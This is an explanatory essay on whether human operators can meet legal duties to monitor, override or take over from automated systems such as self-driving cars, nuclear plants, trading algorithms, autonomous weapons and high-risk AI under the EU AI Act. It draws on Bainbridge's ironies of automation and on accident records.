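# Duties to intervene in highly automated systems: whether people can meet them, and how automation erodes the skills they need

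## What a duty to intervene asks of a person

An intervention duty is a legal or safety requirement that a person monitor, override, stop or take over from an automated system. The person who bears it, the operator, may be a driver, a pilot, a control-room worker or someone who reviews an algorithm's decisions. Such duties arise where a machine does most of a job and the rules require a person to do the rest, usually when something has gone wrong. They protect people only if the operator can carry them out with the information, time and practice that the job provides.

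A driver is reading the news on a car's central screen while the car drives itself along a motorway at 130 km/h. The car detects roadworks it cannot handle and issues a transition demand, a request that the driver resume driving within a set period. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the United Nations' approval standard for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help, sets out what happens next. The screen must shut off at once, but this rule covers only the car's own displays, so it would not interrupt someone reading a book. The warning must escalate within four seconds. Meanwhile, the car keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver does not respond, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began, and automatically slows to a standstill.

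At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds. Stopping then takes at least another nine seconds and 160 metres if the car brakes no harder than 4 m/s², the regulation's normal ceiling. So for an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand more than half a kilometre ahead unless it slows first. For unexpected roadworks, the car must issue the demand when it detects them, and the road that remains depends on how far its sensors reach. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop without waiting ten seconds. These figures all constrain the car, and only experiments with drivers can establish how long someone who has been reading needs to become a competent driver again.

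The car also has to check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. A driver absorbed in the news can still blink and move their head, so the check makes it likely that someone is awake in the seat but doesn't show whether they know what is in the next lane.

### Levels of automation

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A machine does the continuous work while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when necessary. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, argued that designers should choose carefully what to automate because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model separates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and designers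 can automate each function to a different degree. Their scale for decisions has ten levels, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. Near the middle, the computer acts only if the person approves at one level, and acts unless the person vetoes it in time at the next. The difference matters when the person is distracted, because the first computer will do nothing while the second will go ahead.

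SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018). At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's industry guide, *Levels of Automation*, the Level 2 driver must always be ready to take control "with or without warning". At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving within set limits. The driver may look away but must respond when the car requests a takeover, meaning a return to direct human control. The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4, the car can bring itself to a safe stop whenever it fails or reaches its limits, so nobody aboard has to respond.

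SAE International explains the difference between Levels 2 and 3 by comparing the Level 3 driver to a person who hears a fire alarm without having been watching it. The driver should be receptive to signals without monitoring for them, and some signals come from the car's behaviour rather than from a warning. For example, the driver should feel and respond to a lurch to the left when a tie rod in the steering breaks, but SAE does not expect the driver to notice if the glass drops out of the left mirror.

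The car on the motorway fits Level 3 even though it can stop itself safely in some cases. A Level 4 car must be able to do so in every case within its limits. SAE clarified this further in its 2021 revision, as Autonomous Vehicle International reported.

SAE International defines a person's role at each level as what the design expects of them, regardless of what they actually do. A driver who stops watching the road is therefore still the driver, but is neglecting the role. This is a sensible way to write a definition, but it means that a Level 2 or Level 3 label is no evidence that people can do what the design expects.

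### Four steps, any of which can fail

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method, IDHEAS-ECA, for estimating how often people fail at safety-critical tasks, and its breakdown of those tasks is useful for describing an intervention. The operator has to notice a cue, understand it by combining it with other information and a mental model of how the system works, decide what to do, and then act to change something in the physical system. The NRC adds a fifth function, coordination between teams, for cases such as a control room that depends on workers out in the plant. If any step that the task needs fails, the whole intervention fails.

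The driver reading on the motorway must first notice the alarm, then understand that the lane is closing and that a lorry is coming up alongside. The driver must then choose between braking and merging, and do it with hands that were empty a moment ago. Real drivers do not always follow this order. Some brake before they understand the situation, and others spot the lorry halfway through a lane change and have to think again. Separating the steps is still useful because help with one may do nothing for the others. For example, a transition demand makes the need to act much easier to notice but tells the driver little about the lorry.

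The United Nations regulation requires the car to detect every situation in which it needs to hand back control. If it misses one, a driver who was entitled to be reading gets no alarm, and the car's movement may be the only sign that something is wrong.

### Kinds of intervention

"Oversight" and "intervention" cover several jobs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning a system. It notes that each requires enough understanding to see that action is needed and enough control to carry it out. The table separates the five jobs that intervention duties most often involve.

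| Job | What the operator does | Information it takes | Skill it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Compares the system's behaviour with how it should behave | Correct behaviour, and signs of departure from it | Sustained, selective checking |
| Approving | Allows or refuses a proposed action | The facts of the case, from more than the system's own summary | Judgement in the subject |
| Overriding | Replaces one output or control input while the system keeps running | What is wrong with this output, and what would be better | Judgement, plus making the correction |
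| Stopping | Halts the process | Whether halting is safer than going on | Often little beyond reaching the control |
| Taking over | Does the task directly from then on | The full current state of the process | The whole task, often in abnormal conditions |

Stopping is usually a modest step when a benefits decision is in doubt, because the file can wait. But a car that stops in a motorway lane replaces one hazard with another, and an aircraft in flight has no stop button. Overriding and taking over also differ in practice. In the United Nations regulation, an override is a driver's input that takes priority while the system is still active. Switching the system off leaves the driver to do all the driving, so the car must first make sure that the driver has control of the steering.

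Gaube and colleagues rank the aims of oversight by difficulty. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over the task when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the person must find the inadequate output and decide whether to override it. The hardest is what they call synergy, where the person overrules bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that person and machine together do better than either would separately. The ranking fits a radiologist reviewing scans better than a motorway driver, for whom a handover within seconds may be the hardest part of the job.

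### When a duty is feasible

Call an intervention duty feasible, for a stated class of failures, if it meets this condition:

P(correct action and t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act ≤ time budget) ≥ required level

The time budget runs from the first sign that intervention is needed to the last moment at which intervention can prevent harm. It starts when the sign appears, even if nobody notices it. The four terms on the left of the inequality are the times that the steps take, which vary between people and occasions. The formula includes "correct action" because a fast response can still be wrong. A driver who grabs the wheel after two seconds may be well within the budget but still swerve into a lorry. For the same reason, takeover time, which runs from the request or critical event to the operator's first control action, cannot by itself show whether intervention is feasible.

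P is a probability across the people who will hold the job and the failures in the stated class. The class must be explicit because a driver may cope with nearly every motorway exit but hardly ever with a sudden loss of the braking system. The required level of P is a decision about how much risk to accept, so psychology cannot set it. It should rise with the harm at stake.

The NRC calculates something very close to this. Its overall probability of human failure is

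P_failure = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

where P_c is the chance of failing at one of the steps when there is enough time, and P_t is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available. The chance of success is therefore (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t), and the duty is feasible when that product reaches the required level. Suppose operators make a disabling mistake 5 per cent of the time and run out of time 10 per cent of the time. They succeed in 85.5 per cent of cases. A requirement of 90 per cent fails, although a reviewer who looked at errors and time separately would have passed both. Multiplying the two treats them as independent, which is generous, because hurried people make more mistakes. The NRC deals with this by counting time pressure among the twenty factors that can raise P_c, alongside such things as training, distraction and the availability of information.

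Elsewhere, the NRC distinguishes feasibility (whether people can do a task at all) from reliability (how dependably they do it). *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) names the two separately in its title, and the first feasibility criteria in another NRC document are sufficient time, sufficient manpower and available cues. The probability threshold above combines feasibility and reliability. A duty that one operator in three can meet is possible in some sense, but a safety case should not rely on it.

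Average response times are a poor guide to whether people can intervene in time. Chang (2024), in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*, reports that nuclear crews' response times generally fit a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow crews, and that the 95th percentile can be as much as six times the median. If a task had a median of five minutes and a time limit of ten, a ratio of six would mean that about a quarter of crews were still working when time ran out, and that it took half an hour for 95 per cent to finish. With the same median but a ratio of two, which Chang considers a reasonable bound for longer tasks, 95 per cent would finish within the ten minutes.

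Chang acknowledges that the data are limited. They mix crews who went straight to the right procedure with crews who first went wrong and recovered, and they include little on tasks outside the main control room and even less on how the time available varies. In 2024 the NRC was still writing its guidance on the subject. Since the evidence is this limited even in nuclear power, which has simulators and recorded crews, confident claims about feasibility in younger fields deserve some suspicion.

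### Why an intervention fails, and what would fix it

The motorway driver may fail to steer clear of the roadworks because they were not paying attention and missed a sign that an alert person would have seen or heard. Remedies for inattention include earlier or stronger alerts, checks on where the driver is looking, and shorter spells of duty. Chang describes a simulator exercise in which one of fourteen crews failed to recognise that a cooling-water pump had tripped. The alarm panel had been dark just beforehand and nothing about the scenario hid the cue, but no procedure directed the crew to it, so they had to notice it themselves. The comments on their performance attributed the missed alarm to poor practices. In the training data, missed signals came mostly from tasks like this one, where no procedure pointed to the signal. This suggests that a procedure directing someone to the right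 indicator may achieve more than a reminder to stay vigilant.

A second possibility is that the driver could not have known about the fault, because the car's sensors failed without a warning and nothing in its movement showed the fault. Telling the driver to concentrate harder would not help. Gaube and colleagues give a similar example from AI oversight. Unfairness between groups shows up across many decisions, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time may find each refusal reasonable even when the pattern is plainly discriminatory. If the duty stays with that reviewer, he or she is responsible for a harm that he or she cannot prevent. The remedy is to supply the missing information or to give the duty to someone who has it. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight, where a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, where people study results over days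 or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system.

A driver may also see the roadworks, understand them and still handle the car badly. Skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of use, is a familiar worry about automation. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that it can turn an experienced operator back into an inexperienced one. A better alarm would bring the driver to the controls sooner, but only practice, on the real system or a good simulator, restores the skill.

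One way to tell these causes apart after the event is to put an alert, well-practised person in the same seat with the same displays. If that person also fails, information or time was lacking, and it is a mistake to blame the original operator's attention. If the substitute succeeds, the original operator can try again with a clear warning and a full briefing, and failure then suggests lost skill. The causes also mix, since someone who has not driven by hand for months may be both slower to recognise trouble and clumsier in dealing with it. If even an alert, informed and practised substitute runs out of time, no alarm, display or training will make the duty feasible, so the design has to allow more time or the machine has to deal with that failure itself.

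## Bainbridge's argument that automation undermines its human backup

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why an alert, informed and practised operator is so hard to find in an automated plant. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical works and power stations, with some examples from the flight deck. She argued that automating a process leaves its operator with a job that only someone already controlling the process could do. She called this and several related results ironies, meaning outcomes directly opposite to what one would expect.

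### What the designer leaves behind

Designers who see operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. Bainbridge had two objections to this approach. First, designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She had no figures for this because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. Second, designers can automate only what they can work out how to automate, so operators get the remaining tasks. These may be an arbitrary collection, with little thought given to helping operators do them.

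Operators must take over when the automation fails, which requires skill at the controls. Bainbridge cited studies of operators moving a process from one steady level to another. Experienced operators used as few actions as possible, and the output moved quickly and smoothly to its new level. With inexperienced operators, the output swung back and forth around the target. Without practice, people lose, in particular, their judgement of how large a correction to make and when. An operator who has only been monitoring may therefore overcorrect and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own handling is causing the swings. Counteracting the swings adds work when something is already wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

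Knowledge also fades, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators need to know how the process behaves to invent a response to an unfamiliar fault. Bainbridge added that they develop this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The monitors in the automated plants of her day were former manual operators, and she reported a concern that these plants relied on skills the next generation would never acquire.

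The operator also needs to know what the process is doing now. Someone controlling it by hand remembers conclusions, such as what is about to happen and what to do about it, rather than raw readings. These conclusions take time to form. Bainbridge wrote that manual operators may come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm has no time for this and must act on very little information.

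### Watching the machine and checking its decisions

Bainbridge thought monitoring might be a worse problem than taking over, though it looks easier. Citing vigilance studies going back to Mackworth's in 1950, she said that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them, which raises the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the correction is no longer enough.

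Bainbridge also argued that a person cannot reliably check a computer's decisions, even if boredom is not a problem. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the computer was given the job because human judgement was not good enough, human judgement is a poor test of its results. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

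This proves less than it seems to, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. An operator who could never calculate the best sequence of valve movements can still see that a tank is about to overflow. The task is impossible only when the operator cannot spot a bad decision without redoing the machine's reasoning.

The table sets out the whole argument as premises.

| Premise | Kind of claim | Bainbridge's support |
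|---|---|---|
| Some failures remain that a person must handle | Empirical, about the state of engineering | Observation of design practice |
| Handling them takes more skill than routine running | Empirical, with exceptions | Reasoning from the fact that something is usually wrong |
| Manual skill and usable knowledge fade, or never form, without practice | Empirical | Comparisons of novices with experienced operators, and general facts about memory |
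| Knowledge of the current state takes time to build | Empirical | Her earlier work on operators' memory, and control-room custom |
| People cannot watch effectively for rare events for long | Empirical | Vigilance experiments |
| Nobody can check in real time a computer that decides faster and better | Conceptual, if no easier check exists | Argument |
| Automation takes away the practice and involvement that would keep the operator ready | Empirical, and dependent on the design | Argument |

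These premises imply that automation can leave an operator with a duty that he or she cannot meet. The conclusion doesn't need every premise, since an intervention fails if any one of its steps fails. But nearly all of the premises are empirical, and how far they hold varies from job to job. For example, a driver who takes over for a planned motorway exit needs no unusual skill. For most jobs, then, the argument shows that automation makes successful intervention less likely, but the size of the effect has to be measured.

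Her evidence was uneven. The comparison of novices with experienced operators shows the value of skill, but it did not follow anyone losing it. Later studies of pilots have tried to measure that loss. She cited no study for her figure of a quarter to half an hour, which describes a custom in plants where conditions changed slowly and does not show how long a driver needs. Experiments supported the half-hour limit on watching, and later vigilance experiments bear on how far it applies outside the laboratory.

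### When to rely on a person, and how to help

Bainbridge argued that whether a person or a machine should have the last word depends on how fast a failure develops and how difficult and expensive it is to shut the process down. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have to be stabilised instead. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening.

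Some failures develop within a few seconds and without warning. Even an operator who had been controlling the process by hand would have no knowledge that helped. Bainbridge argued that such failures need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

For somewhat slower failures, operators may gain time by using responses they have practised until they can carry them out without thinking. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and enough knowledge of the possible failures to ensure that the drills cover every kind. If the response takes more actions than a person can make in the time available, the machine should make some of them. Bainbridge notes in her remarks on training that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. Practised responses therefore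 protect only against failures that someone has already thought of.

For the cases that still need a person, she proposed several remedies:

- Alarms should draw attention to rare events, with further alarms to show when an alarm has failed. Some analysis should sort them, since a mass of flashing red lights only confuses people.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. They should also watch for unusual movements in the process that their own corrections might hide.
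- The most important readings should reach the operator through direct wiring, in case the computer displays go down in the emergency.
- If a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.
- Operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Where that is out of the question, they need simulator practice.

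She rejected the idea of making the computer fail more often to keep people awake, because operators would stop trusting it.

All of these remedies have drawbacks. Slowing a computer to human speed removes part of the reason for installing it, and adding alarms to monitor other alarms still leaves the question of who monitors the added ones. The case for practice by hand is the clearest. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators got this practice, apparently without permission, by switching the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She saw this as a sign of how much skill matters to people, who otherwise have a boring and highly responsible job with no chance to acquire the abilities it demands.

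Bainbridge's last irony also concerned training. Operators gain experience by handling alarms in their ordinary work, so they gain almost none at a plant that seldom needs them to step in. The most successful automation may therefore need the greatest investment in training. Because the most important faults may be ones nobody has foreseen, Bainbridge wanted this training to teach general strategies. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence.

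### The accident record

Bainbridge cited no accidents, but Barry Strauch, who investigated accidents for the US National Transportation Safety Board, later compared her claims with several in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017). In one, a cruise ship's officers had entered the wrong sea state into its automatic navigation system, and the ship began to wander. The officers raised the limit on how sharply the ship could turn, which silenced the alarms but made the steering worse. They then left the second mate in charge. He switched the system off and steered by hand, as operators are generally advised to do when automation behaves strangely. His corrections produced larger and larger swings until the ship heeled over by 24 degrees, injuring 298 people. Bainbridge had predicted almost exactly this, including that the operator would be unable to tell a fault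 in the system from a fault in his own steering.

In another of Strauch's cases, a Boeing 747 lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course by making larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The pilots recovered control and landed. This fits Bainbridge's warning that automation can hide a failure until it is beyond control. Investigators thought the pilots would probably have avoided the dive if the captain had taken manual control promptly.

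Strauch found the same lapse in three landing accidents, in 1984, 2009 and 2013. Each crew had left the airspeed to the automatic throttle and did not notice when the speed went wrong. In the 2013 crash, the throttle had changed, without any fault, to a mode that no longer controlled speed, and the crew did not know it could do this. Their airline discouraged even occasional manual flying, the opposite of what Bainbridge had recommended thirty years earlier.

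Strauch concluded that the ironies were unresolved. Baxter and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, reached the same view after reviewing three fields where technology plays a critical role. Yet Strauch also reported that accidents had become rarer in aviation, oil refining and nuclear power. Around 1983, two or three major air transport accidents a year were not uncommon in the United States. When he wrote, the country's most recent fatal airline jet accident had been in 2013. He attributed the improvement to better hardware, software, procedures, oversight and training, and to systems that warn pilots about terrain and other aircraft.

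The best reply to Strauch's cases is that they don't include the number of times operators had to intervene. Accident reports are mostly about interventions that failed, since investigators seldom examine a crew that notices a falling airspeed and corrects it. The cases can show that Bainbridge's ironies occur in practice, sometimes in detail, but not how often operators fail or whether they are getting worse. The falling accident rate doesn't refute Bainbridge either, because it depends on both how often automation fails and how often operators then fail to recover.

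### A safer system with a less achievable duty

Those two quantities can move in opposite directions. The number of unrecovered failures is

unrecovered failures = failures needing intervention × chance that intervention fails

A hypothetical plant has 1,000 such failures in every million hours of operation, and its operators fail to recover 5 per cent of them, leaving 50 unrecovered. Better automation then cuts the failures to 10, but the operators are out of practice and fail to recover half of them, leaving 5. The plant is ten times safer by this measure, but the operators' chance of success has dropped from 95 per cent to 50. If the duty requires success in 90 per cent of cases, they can no longer meet it.

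Even if the operators in this example failed every time, only 10 failures would go unrecovered, still far fewer than 50. When operators start out failing 5 per cent of the time, making failures more than twenty times rarer will reduce the number left unrecovered, however bad the operators become. A good safety record is therefore weak evidence that people can meet their duties to intervene, and their inability to do so is weak evidence that the system is dangerous.

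Strauch quotes a related claim by the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who calls it the automation conundrum. She says that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its overseers are to know what is going on and be able to take over.

But the drop to 50 per cent does not by itself show that operators have lost skill. Suppose that 10 of the original 1,000 failures were hard, and that operators missed 5 of these and 45 of the other 990. If automation now handles the 990 and operators still miss 5 of the hard 10, the share they miss rises from 5 per cent to 50 per cent, although they are as skilled as before. The rate rises because they no longer handle the easy cases, and Bainbridge warned that automation takes away the easy parts of the job. To show that skill has declined, a study has to compare the same kinds of failure before and after automation.

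Counting failures also treats them all as equally harmful. If those that remain do more than ten times as much harm on average as the earlier ones, total harm will rise even though the count has fallen tenfold. The calculation also leaves out mistaken interventions. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* offers a fuller method for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures, based on the misses and false alarms of each, the consequences of right and wrong decisions, and how often failures occur. False alarms matter more as the automation improves. Suppose an operator wrongly intervenes 100 times in a million hours. This is a minor nuisance if there are 1,000 real failures in that time, but if there are only 10, most of the operator's interventions will be mistakes, and the cruise ship case shows that an intervention can itself do harm.

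The same numbers can be used to estimate the value of the training in Bainbridge's last irony. If training brought the operators' failure rate back down to 5 per cent, unrecovered failures would fall from 5 to 0.5 per million hours. That reduction would justify a great deal of simulator time if each failure were an airliner crash, but perhaps not if each were a spoiled batch of paint. Where the training isn't worth its cost, it would be more honest to drop the duty to intervene than to keep it and blame operators for failing half the time.

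### Is human variability a weakness or an asset?

Bainbridge's account focuses on what people do badly when automation sidelines them. The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker object to that emphasis throughout human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In *The ironies of 'human factors'* (2024), they argue that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability to remove, when it is "an indispensable asset". Designers work from an imagined version of the job, and the real job always differs. People adapt to the difference, so attempts to make them behave uniformly can remove the adaptation that keeps the system working.

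In one of their examples, new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery did not suit the way anaesthetic teams worked. Staff devised an elaborate routine for connecting and labelling the sensors and setting up the screen before each operation, so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the equipment never produced it without their help.

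This objection extends Bainbridge's argument more than it refutes it, because she also thought that procedures could not cover everything and that operators had to fill the gaps. It does weaken the calculation above, which counts only the failures that call for an intervention. Everyday adjustments like the anaesthetic teams' prevent some problems from becoming failures. If automation removes the people who make these adjustments, there will be new failures that the old records don't include, and a forecast that failures will become 100 times rarer has to allow for them.

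In *Safety-III*, a critique of Hollnagel's wider approach to safety, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) gives the best reply. She denies that engineers generally see people as a liability, since they keep people in systems because people can adapt. But adaptability helps only if the system is designed to alert people when something is wrong, give them accurate information in time and provide a means to act. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the operators were highly trained and tried to improvise, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment in the basement, leaving them without working instruments or the power they needed to bring the plant under control.

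Hollnagel and Dekker's own discussion of the Boeing 737 MAX supports her point. In two crashes, software pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not adapt because nobody had told them the software existed.

Leveson also defends learned procedures for emergencies that leave only seconds to respond. A pilot twenty seconds from a crash has no time to reason from first principles, and a driver who had to work out how to stop the car each time would often crash. Variation is harmful in such cases because the slowest responses come too late. Inventing a new response is valuable when a fault is unfamiliar and there is time to think, which is also when Bainbridge thought people performed best.

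## What laws and safety rules require of human overseers

Bainbridge thought that how fast a failure develops should determine whether a person or a machine handles it. Few laws make that distinction. Laws may require a person to watch the system continuously, respond when prompted, review its decisions before they take effect, or be able to stop it. One job can include several of these duties.

| Type of duty | Who bears it | What the person must know | Time the rule allows | Proof that people can comply |
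|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch continuously | The driver of a Level 2 car; a trading firm, through its staff | How the system should be behaving at this moment | None for the driver; traders get an alert within five seconds | A driving licence; yearly stress tests of a trading firm's controls |
| Respond when asked | The driver, under German law | That a request has come, and what the traffic is doing | "Without delay" | A driving licence |
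| Review before a decision takes effect | The organisation that uses the system, under the EU's AI Act | The facts of the case and the system's limits | No figure | None |
| Hold the power to stop | The system's maker and user, under the AI Act; the trading firm; the armed forces | Whether stopping is safer than going on | No figure for the person | Tests of the equipment, and some training |

Most of the proof in the last column is about the machine. Nuclear and airline rules are unusual in requiring operators to demonstrate their own skills regularly.

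### Taking over a car without delay

Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act, added in 2017, places the duty to intervene on the driver personally. While an automated system is driving, the driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. The driver must take over without delay when the system requests it, or when the driver realises, or ought to realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

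This last requirement is hard to reconcile with the permission to look away. Suppose the manufacturer's instructions rule out heavy snow, snow starts to fall, and the car doesn't react. A driver absorbed in a book is allowed to be reading, but a court may later decide that the snow was obvious. The section does not specify how often a driver who is reading should look up.

Germany's Road Traffic Act sets no limit in seconds for a driver to take over. The driver must act "without delay", which the Civil Code defines as without culpable delay. On that reading, a driver who takes fifteen seconds because nobody could do it faster has complied, even if the car has already crashed. This is fair to the driver but doesn't protect other road users. Their protection depends on the car, which under section 1a of the Act must signal the need for a takeover early enough. Section 1a doesn't define "enough",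 so the figures come from technical rules such as UN Regulation No. 157.

### Watching and stopping trading algorithms

A trading algorithm is a program that decides when to buy or sell, at what price and in what quantity. Under European Commission Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must monitor its algorithms in real time while they are sending orders. Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and risk-control staff independent of that trader must monitor it. The firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. The firm must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders.

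An algorithm sending 1,000 orders a second would send 5,000 in the five seconds before the alert appeared, and cancelling unexecuted orders doesn't reverse trades that have gone through. The regulation therefore also requires automatic limits on prices, order sizes and the number of messages. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff switches it back on. This is close to what Bainbridge recommended for fast failures, and it leaves a person only the slower decision about whether to restart.

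Firms must employ enough staff who understand the algorithms and how to monitor them. Firms must also test once a year whether their systems and controls, including monitoring and the kill functionality, can withstand market stress. One test runs the system at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test can show that the kill functionality works under load, but the regulation sets no limit on how long a trader may take to decide to use it.

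### Human judgement in the use of weapons

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, so a person need not approve every shot. The judgment may come earlier, when a commander decides to activate the weapon in a particular place for a particular period. If the weapon can't keep within the limits the commander intended, it must break off the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

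The directive also describes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, whose design must let the operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even when the weapon malfunctions. The number of seconds the operator has to do this depends on the weapon.

The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. It exempts some supervised weapons, including those that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided those weapons target equipment rather than people. There is a case for the exemption, because a defender facing incoming missiles can't wait for lengthy deliberation. But supervisors also have the least time to correct a mistake in these engagements, so their supervision is weak grounds for a lighter review.

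The directive requires the armed forces to test the weapons realistically and train the people who use them. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, and the procedures for switching functions on and off must be clear. The directive sets no minimum success rate for operators in stopping mistaken engagements.

### What the AI Act requires of providers

The European Union's AI Act provides for human review, the power to stop a system, and a general duty to monitor it. Its oversight rules apply to high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and border control, as well as safety components of some products. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

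Article 14 covers design. Its first paragraph requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively" while it is in use, but the article doesn't define "effectively" (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The purpose of oversight, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during intended use and foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The overseer is therefore left to manage the risks that engineers could not remove, much as Bainbridge's operators were left with the tasks that designers could not automate.

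The third paragraph makes oversight proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under the fourth paragraph, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
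- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These abilities roughly match the four steps of an intervention, but the list omits the time those steps take and the overseer's ability to do the task unaided. For example, a recruiter who disregards a ranking of 300 applicants still has to choose whom to interview.

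The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match could be especially damaging in these areas.

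### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the July 2026 text of Article 26, which covers how organisations use and staff these systems. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the support they need. Deployers may organise their own resources as they choose when carrying out the measures the provider has specified. If they control the input data, they must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

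Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act defines, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must report serious incidents immediately and retain the logs they control for at least six months, with some exceptions. The duty to suspend use falls on the organisation, so a reviewer who spots the problem may need a manager to act.

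The law also requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, and deployers to tell people when such a system makes or assists decisions about them. Public bodies must register their use of these systems. Deployers must use the provider's information in any legally required data protection assessment, and cooperate with regulators. Police who use such a system to search recorded footage for a suspect generally need authorisation, and cannot make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on a match.

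Neither article places a duty on the individual overseer, so a recruiter who approves every ranking without reading it breaches neither, although the employer may have chosen, trained or supported the recruiter badly. The German rule, by contrast, makes the driver personally responsible for responding. The articles put responsibility on the organisations that control the interface and the workload, but those organisations can meet many of the requirements through documentation alone. Under Article 27, public bodies and some other deployers must describe their oversight measures in an assessment before first use and notify the authority of it, but they do not have to show that the measures work.

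Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on one takes on the provider's duties, including those in Article 14.

### Dates, standards and guidance

The EU has postponed both articles. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' note *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies to check compliance.

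The amendment left the wording of the two oversight articles unchanged but weakened a broader duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of that literacy, a duty that is easier to meet with training that staff do not retain.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general requirements into technical ones. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, providers that follow it can presume they meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the subjects on which it requested standards. The draft was still at the consultation stage in autumn 2026. DIN, Germany's standards body, published it on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).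 A related standard on quality management was further along. Its formal approval vote closed in June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it as neither published nor harmonised.

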